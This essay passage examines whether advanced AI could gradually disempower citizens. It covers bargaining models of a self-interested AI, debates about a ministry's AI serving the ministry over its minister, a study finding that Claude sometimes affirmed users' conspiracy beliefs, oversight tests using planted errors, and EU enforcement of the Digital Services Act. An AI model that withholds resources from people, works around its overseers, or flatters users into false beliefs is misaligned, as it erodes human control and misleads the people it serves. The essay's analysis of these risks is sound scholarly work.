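Kulveit and colleagues support the second premise mainly with evidence from *rentier states*, which fund themselves with income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government.

The wider evidence on oil is mixed. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it discovered its large oil fields and remains one. But it still taxes its workers heavily, so it does not show what would happen to a democracy that stopped needing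 its workers.

Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most of them no longer work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in taxes, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote in large numbers. This suggests that law and the vote can protect people whose work the state does not need. But pensioners live among workers who are fond of them and expect to grow old themselves, so these protections may be harder to maintain in a state that needs nobody's work.

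Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections and laws matter, but add that people have to carry laws out and can refuse to. On this view, a vote gets part of its strength from the soldiers, clerks and taxpayers who would stop cooperating if a government ignored it. According to 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud thinks democracy resulted from competition between countries, not from moral enlightenment. If he is right, the same competition could favour less democratic states once educated workers are no longer an advantage.

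Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, turns the premise about need into a bargaining model. People and AI divide one unit of resources. People need a share x to be as well off as they were before AI, and without their help the AI would be only a fraction θ as productive. If the AI cares nothing for people, it gains by giving them x only when

1 − x > θ

The AI benefits from sharing resources with people if it produces more after sharing than it would by keeping everything and working alone. Suppose AI has made resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of them, and that a tenth is also enough to keep people working. The AI then produces more by sharing as long as it would be less than 90% as productive alone. Once it could be 95% as productive alone, people can keep their tenth only if they can threaten to reduce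 the AI's output by more than 5% of its potential.

If AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it, so the same calculation could describe a government and its citizens. Mohseni also lets the stronger party care about people, and enough care can protect them even when they have no bargaining power. Ministers who sincerely believe that citizens should rule might care enough. But in a version with competing AI systems, those that keep more for themselves spread unless something reliably punishes them, as elections now punish selfish politicians. The model assumes that people will lose their bargaining power but does not show it, and it cannot be used to predict how long a democratic culture would last after that.

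### Who would be left with power?

The researcher Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the argument does not explain how everyone could lose power. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Governments could also tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. The heads of leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a way to prevent it.

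Davidson thinks the convincing scenarios in which people lose influence over their institutions depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group holding power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also points out that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if it was well aligned and more competent than they are.

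Jan Kulveit replies in *Also very rough response* that much depends on what "aligned" means. He accepts that AI would not disempower people if it carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But he expects a ministry's AI to serve the ministry's interests, even against the minister who is nominally in charge. He compares this to the position of the British king. Medieval kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money, but today His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name and he has almost no say in them.

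Another reader pointed out that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The history may therefore suggest open conflict rather than a slow drift. Davidson asked why ministers would not notice and correct an AI system that was serving the ministry instead of them. That seems a fair question, although ministers already complain that they cannot get their departments to do what they want.

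The two sides also disagree about how safe it would be to live on investments. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that someone who loses her savings today can still work, but someone who lives entirely on investments may starve if the state stops protecting those investments. Property would then depend on the state's goodwill more than it does now. Property would also protect only the people who own it, and Davidson agrees that economic power would become much more concentrated.

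Davidson's version would harm democracy. If a few hundred owners and officials kept control, nearly everyone else would lose self-rule, even though humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because humans would still be deciding its future.

### Could citizens use AI to defend themselves?

Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose AI delegates that could argue for people and keep up with institutions that use AI. The tenants who used legal software to win their appeal are a small-scale example of how this might work.

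Such help could solve some of the problem. In the imagined country, an assistant could have told citizens at the start that the new tax system would weaken their position. While the government still needed their work, they could then have demanded shares in the AI companies or rules requiring humans to command the police. An assistant could also help thousands of strangers find a common demand.

Fifteen years later, the assistant could do less to help. It could explain the cut in payments perfectly and draft an excellent objection, but it could not make a strike more costly to the government. The government would also have its own AI, probably a better one. In the budget experiments by Anthis and colleagues, agents that ran on one model had more influence than the others, so giving every citizen an assistant would not give them equal power. Citizens would also need to choose assistants that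 told them unwelcome things, and people often prefer agreeable ones.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He thinks these stories come close to technological determinism because they describe AI changing society while the public looks on. He finds that the argument by Kulveit and colleagues includes feedback that makes each loss worse but none that slows the process.

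He wants such scenarios to include several social mechanisms. People act on what they believe AI will do, which may differ from what it does. They form movements and countermovements. Early decisions can lock a country into one path, as Britain's choice of a standard railway gauge did in 1846. The European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, so he thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely. He expects some people to grow attached to AI companions and defend them, and others to feel that AI limits their freedom and rebel.

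Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectations of very advanced AI cause reactions strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before such AI exists. Warning that people will lose influence could then prevent that loss, much as Merton thought Marx had slowed the impoverishment of workers by predicting it.

His historical examples are less encouraging than this suggests. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, faced thousands of government soldiers and had little lasting success, as he acknowledges. Hollywood's writers did better when they went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI, but the studios still needed writers. Resistance seems most likely to work while people have something to withhold, such as their labor, so the mechanisms Jedlička describes could stop the process early but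 fail later.

Resistance also requires people to notice a loss. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that they may not notice if AI gradually changes their culture, because culture shapes the preferences they use to judge the change. A generation raised on AI advice might see no reason to want a say in government. This is possible but hard to test, because contented people might have lost something without noticing or might have lost nothing they valued. The argument also applies less well to a cut in income, which anyone can see.

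Kulveit and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Jedlička. In their original paper, they considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and argued that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that AI could help governments predict and prevent unrest. Jedlička is right that this leaves the conflict itself largely unexamined. But he does not estimate how likely resistance is to succeed either, and he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those already in power.

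### Disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants

The most direct data come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of individuals that analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower her in three ways:

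- It convinces her that the forest is only scrubland.
- It pressures her into ranking economic growth above nature, when she would not do so herself.
- It drafts a public comment for her that does not express her view.

A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

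Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million daily conversations. In typical cases, the assistant assured people that they were victims of a conspiracy or had a divine mission. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software.

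The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something that did not fit their values, such as sending a message the assistant had written and immediately regretting it. The true rates may be higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret what they did.

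Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their values got a smaller share than average. The higher ratings fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that people rate agreeable answers highly. Moderate and severe potential also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

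### From individuals to societies

These results support one part of the larger argument, that people may like an assistant that leaves them worse informed or less independent. They provide very little evidence about whether institutions will stop needing people. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. Likewise, a citizen of the imagined country who saw exactly what was happening, sincerely objected to it and voted accordingly might still have no influence, and she would not appear in the data.

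Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory can still influence institutions, because their vote still counts. If chatbots mislead equal numbers of people in opposite directions, the election result may not change. It could change if they all mislead people in the same direction, but a study of separate conversations at one company cannot detect that pattern.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two kinds of disempowerment could be connected. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it. If their work with AI expresses their values less faithfully, more of the economy and culture will drift away from what people value. The researchers did not test this, and nearly 40% of the conversations they studied were about software, where they found few problems.

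Researchers would have to study institutions directly to learn whether people are losing influence over them. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the complexity of laws, and how well voting and other democratic mechanisms still influence policy. In regions where AI replaces paid work sooner than elsewhere, researchers could also check whether governments spend less on schools and training and become more willing to ignore strikes and public opinion.

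## Foreseeing side effects and answering for them

Suppose a company ranks its feed by predicted replies, and after two years its own researchers report that the ranking makes users more hostile to people who vote differently. The managers never wanted this, but they read the report, discuss it and leave the ranking alone. Before the report, they could honestly plead ignorance. Afterwards, the hostility is still unintended, but that is a much weaker excuse because the managers know what will happen if they carry on. They now have to justify keeping the ranking.

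### Can a known harm be permissible?

The best-known philosophical account of such cases is the *doctrine of double effect*. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm that she foresees as a side effect of doing good, even if causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. The doctrine goes back to the theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence as long as he does not intend the death. Suppose one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that 20 people who live beside it will die, and another bombs 20 people in their homes to frighten the enemy into surrender. The doctrine can permit the first raid but not the second.

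The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions, which are roughly:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person does not want the bad effect, and would avoid it if she could get the good effect without it.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one. This is the *proportionality* condition.

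The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people must also accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the foreseen harm. The doctrine of double effect therefore does not permit every unintended harm. For example, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he aims only to stop the pain.

Ranking posts is neutral in itself, so the company meets the first condition. The third depends on how hostility is connected to replies. If people reply because a post insults them, the company seems to use the quarrel to get replies. The managers could answer that they want only replies and would be just as happy with friendly ones. It is hard to say when a harm is so close to the means that a person must intend both, which philosophers call the *problem of closeness*. Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether someone deliberately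 involves the victims in something because their involvement serves her purpose. By that standard, a company that promotes quarrels to get replies is using the people it provokes, and it needs a stronger justification than if the hostility were a by-product.

Hostility might be a by-product. In the 2024 preprint of the reranking experiment on X, hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. But if so, the company could remove much of the hostility without losing much engagement, and the second condition would require it to. Facebook was in a similar position once it learned it could stop rewarding angry reactions without making users less active.

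Proportionality is the hardest condition to check. Suppose the ranking earns an extra 20 million euros a year, or 40 cents for each of 50 million users, and leaves each user half a degree colder towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. Nobody knows what half a degree of warmth between political opponents is worth, and the users who lose it don't receive the money. Walzer's requirement to keep the harm as low as possible is easier to apply. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tried reduced polarisation slightly, with little loss in the time users spent on the platforms, so a company that refused even to test one could hardly claim to meet that requirement.

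### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

In *What is cybernetics?*, the British management consultant Stafford Beer (2002) argued much more bluntly that the purpose of a system is what it does. He thought this was a better starting point than good intentions. In an earlier book he described waiting for car parts that the manufacturer moved slowly between garages. The company may have done this to avoid tying up money in stock, but to Beer it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He accepted that the purpose depends on who is looking. Someone who reads insults all week could likewise call their feed a system for producing insults.

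Stafford Beer's maxim is that the purpose of a system is what it does (POSIWID). The blogger Scott Alexander objects on Astral Codex Ten that the purpose of New York's buses would then be to emit carbon dioxide, and the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients. A reader gives a better defence of Beer in Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, saying that Beer's clients kept defending systems that did not work by repeating what the systems were for. On this reading, managers who know the results and carry on have accepted those results as the real purpose. Alexander replies to a similar argument that it makes the word "purpose" too broad to be useful, since a bus company also knows about its fumes.

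The legal philosopher Antony Duff suggested testing whether someone intends a result by asking whether she would count her action as a failure if the result did not happen. The managers would be pleased if the hostility vanished and the replies kept coming, but they would soon change the ranking if only the hostility remained. Hostility is therefore not their purpose, contrary to Beer's maxim, though the maxim is a good reply to managers who answer every complaint by describing their mission. Because the managers chose to accept the hostility, it is a "permitted outcome" in de Zwart's sense.

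People's impressions of intention are also unreliable. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approved a profitable programme and said he did not care how it affected the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally. Someone angry with a platform may therefore conclude, partly because she disapproves of the harm, that its managers intended it. It is safer to ask what the managers knew, what else they could have done and what they would have had to give up to do it.

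### Harm from many permissible acts

The managers made one decision that affected everyone, but nobody made such a decision about a council's queue of complaints. Each resident had a valid complaint and was entitled to send it.

Her letter still delays other people. If a council's only complaints officer takes 20 minutes to answer it, each of the 3,000 people behind her in the queue waits 20 minutes longer. None of them would notice the delay, but it adds up to 1,000 hours. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act makes no perceptible difference by itself. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases every victim's pain by too little to feel.

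But the torturers have no good reason to press the button, whereas the resident needs her benefit restored. Everyone else in the queue has a similar reason, so it makes little sense to blame them for the delay. The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought responsibility in such cases should be forward-looking. In her view, people who contribute to a harmful arrangement share a duty to change it, and those with more power over it, or more to gain from it, should do more.

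That suggests comparing what each candidate can see and change. The *developer* builds the system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use.

| Candidate | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results, and how people use its own product | How the system works for everyone |
| Deployer | Effects on its own service | The settings, or whether to use the system at all |
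| User | Her own result | Her own use |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | The rules for all companies at once |

The company that runs a social media feed is both its developer and its deployer. The company holds the data, controls the ranking and takes the profit, so it bears most of the responsibility for the feed's side effects. Users who follow hostile accounts share a little of it.

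The complaints queue is different. The chatbot's developer could make the letters shorter and more accurate, but if the chatbot refused to write them, people with good claims would go without help. The council did not cause the surge, yet it owes residents an answer, and only it can hire more staff. The duty to repair a harm may therefore fall on someone who is not to blame for it.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn against pushing responsibility for safety down to front-line developers and users. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) Car makers once benefited from the view that reckless drivers caused crashes, which their industry promoted until Ralph Nader argued in 1965 that responsibility for car safety was shared across society. Kroll and colleagues point out that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, so checking each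 component is not enough.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend naming someone who is responsible for a deployed system from end to end. This would help in a company or a hospital if that person has the authority to stop the system. But when a queue grows because residents use ten chatbots from ten companies, nobody runs all ten, so the recommendation would not help.

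### The Collingridge dilemma

All of this assumes that somebody knows about the harm. Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people tend to learn what a technology does only after they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

The side effects of feeds, for example, are hard to detect early. A simple experiment needs about 17,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, about the fall in polarisation that Stray and colleagues measured. A start-up with 5,000 users could not expect to detect such an effect. Ten years later, the company has 50 million users and can easily find enough people to test. By then, however, political parties have hired staff who know how to provoke replies, and the company has promised investors the income from those replies.

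Collingridge advised accepting that forecasts will often be wrong and preferring technologies that people can correct. For example, a council that tries an AI system for its letters could keep its old software and enough trained staff to switch back. This costs money every year and looks wasteful if nothing goes wrong.

Often, however, the main problem is a failure to act on what people already know. Kroll and colleagues draw on decades of research into disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold, but the organisation did not respond. Better forecasting would not have been enough in such cases. A company that blames the dilemma should be able to show that it did not know about the side effect while change was easy, and that something more than lost income made change difficult later.

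### Assessment, experiments and error correction

The oldest answer to the dilemma is *technology assessment*, in which experts study a technology's likely effects and advise the people who decide about it. The US Congress had an office for this from 1972 until it ended the office's funding in 1995, and several European parliaments still have one. Assessors are better at finding effects that follow from how a product works than at foreseeing how people will adapt to it. An assessor who studied Facebook's 2018 plan to reward comments could have predicted more comments, but could only have guessed that party staff in Poland would respond by writing more attacks.

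The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2016 that the introduction of such technologies should be treated as an experiment on society and held to standards similar to those for other experiments. Among other conditions, the people in charge should start small, monitor what happens, be able to stop, and get some form of consent from those at risk. For example, a government could let benefit offices in five regions use an AI system for a year and compare them with offices in five other regions that continue as before.

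It is hard to get consent from everyone a product affects when some of them never use it. Even users may not know that they are in an experiment. In 2012, Facebook changed the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's feeds for a week without asking for their specific consent, and many were angry when they found out two years later. A small trial can also miss effects that appear only once almost everyone has adopted the product.

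Monitoring depends on choosing the right things to measure. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose scoring the severity of AI's harms to democracy and giving affected communities a say alongside technical experts. Their plan would be phased in over about six years and would make these assessments compulsory for systems such as automated political advertising. They have not yet tested the score on real incidents, and they acknowledge that it is unclear who may legitimately speak for a community. They also acknowledge that the score may not capture the erosion of civic trust, so an official who relied on it alone could miss that harm, much as a company that tracks only clicks can miss the harm its product does.

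Another approach is to protect people's ability to notice and correct mistakes, whatever those mistakes turn out to be. Kasneci and Kasneci want safety reviewers to check whether an AI system strengthens or weakens this ability before anyone counts faster work as progress. They warn of "fictional human oversight", in which a person approves each decision but lacks the time, evidence or authority to reject one.

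One of their measures is the share of planted errors that officials catch. For example, managers at a benefits office could slip 50 wrong recommendations into the 5,000 that officials review each month. If the officials catch 40 a month in the first year and 15 a month in the third, the office is losing its ability to correct the system, even if the system has become more accurate. Without the planted errors, managers could not tell whether officials approve nearly everything because the AI is good or because they have stopped reading the recommendations.

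An official who checks for wrong outputs can correct errors but will miss many side effects of success, because they don't involve errors. Every letter in the council's queue may be correct, and every post in an angry feed may be one the ranking system predicted people would reply to.

### Europe's laws on civic discourse

Some laws now address these effects directly. Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the risks that come from the design, operation or use of their services. These risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Because the duty covers actual and foreseeable effects, a company cannot escape it by showing that it meant no harm. Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate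 and effective measures against the risks.

The companies write the assessments themselves and publish versions of them. In a typical report, the company estimates how severe and likely each risk would be without safeguards, lists the safeguards, and gives a lower estimate for the risk that remains. Outsiders can rarely check whether the safeguards justify the lower estimate. In 2025, a coalition of civil society groups that studied the first round complained that the reports contained too little data and too little about the design of recommender systems.

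A company can also leave a system out of its reports. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, the chatbot built into the platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok alter photographs of real people, and it produced thousands of sexualised images of children. One of the reports had rated the spread of child abuse material on X a "low risk item". This harm came from misuse and failed safeguards rather than from a system meeting its objective, but a company could just as easily omit an effect on public debate from its report.

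A company can identify a risk and still not act on it. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission accused the owner of Facebook and Instagram of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. The risk had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. Meta can reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover.

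The case closest to engagement ranking concerns TikTok. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* described "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called the case the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based ranking. TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but it calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

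Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' stated preferences. That may well help someone who wants to stop seeing videos about dieting. It could work less well for politics, since the feeds that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences contained less content from the opposing political side but about as much hostility towards that side.

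Other recent enforcement has also focused on issues outside public debate. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports a July finding about addictive features of Facebook and Instagram, such as endless scrolling. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, also focuses on children's safety and addictive design. X received a fine of 120 million euros in late 2025, and the Commission accepted its proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X* (2026) says X's plan concerns transparency. This could help indirectly, since outside researchers need a platform's data to detect an effect on politics.

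Regulators have paid attention to elections. In December 2024, the European Commission opened a case about TikTok's handling of election risks after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. It also published election guidelines that year. On 10 November 2026, the Commission's *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* announced a new draft, which covers generative AI and safer recommender systems. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, expects the Commission to adopt the draft before the end of the year.

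Regulators have understandably made more progress on scams and children's safety. No document shows how much angrier an election became the way a bank statement can show what a fraud victim lost. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the law over images of child abuse, which are plainly illegal, it is unlikely to do better with more disputed harms. Article 34 also does not cover harms that build up across smaller services. If ten chatbots with five million European users each flood public offices with letters, the article applies to none of them because each is too small.

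The Council of Europe, which has 46 member countries and is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must seek to protect democratic processes, including people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. It does not provide for fines like those in the EU's Digital Services Act, and each country has some choice about how to deal with private companies.

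The Council's impact assessment method, HUDERIA, is voluntary guidance. Assessors look at where an organisation will use a system, consult the people it may affect, and judge how serious, widespread, reversible and likely each harm is. They then plan how to reduce the harms and review the plan as things change. Reversibility matters because it is harder to bring back a closed newspaper than to restore an earlier ranking formula. But assessors using this method examine one system at a time, so they too could miss a harm that many systems cause together.

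### Should officials judge public debate?

A law that protects debate gives somebody the power to decide when debate is unhealthy, and governments have an interest in that decision. An official might sincerely believe that an angry campaign against a new tax damages civic discourse, even though the campaigners consider it part of democracy. Companies may also remove lawful posts for fear of a fine, without any official asking them to.

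There are grounds for this worry. In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, the European commissioner Thierry Breton wrote to Musk to warn him about the spread of harmful content and remind him of his duties under the Digital Services Act. The Commission said that Breton had not agreed the timing or wording with its president. Republicans in the US Congress have since called the Act a tool of foreign censorship. Vergnolle reports heavy pressure from the US administration to scale back its enforcement.

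Defenders of the Act can point out that it also requires platforms to protect freedom of expression and that companies can challenge decisions in court. Regulators could reduce the danger further by judging how a feed ranks posts rather than which opinions do well. A rule against ranking by predicted replies, for example, would apply equally to every party.

Such a rule could still have unequal effects. Suppose two parties each get ten million views a month, and ranking by replies accounts for four million of the first party's views but only one million of the second party's. Without that ranking, the first would have six million views and the second nine million. The first party would suspect that this was the aim, especially if the second was in government. The existing ranking isn't neutral either, since it gave the first party three million more views than it gave the second.

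If officials are not allowed to interfere with the ranking, the company's owner continues to decide how it affects debate. It may be best to have independent researchers measure a ranking's effects, an elected parliament decide in public which methods to forbid, and a regulator without ties to the government of the day enforce the rule. The Commission is not such a regulator, because it proposes laws and pursues a political programme as well as enforcing the Act. But voters have some power over the Commission that they lack over the owner of X, because they can eventually replace the politicians who appoint it.
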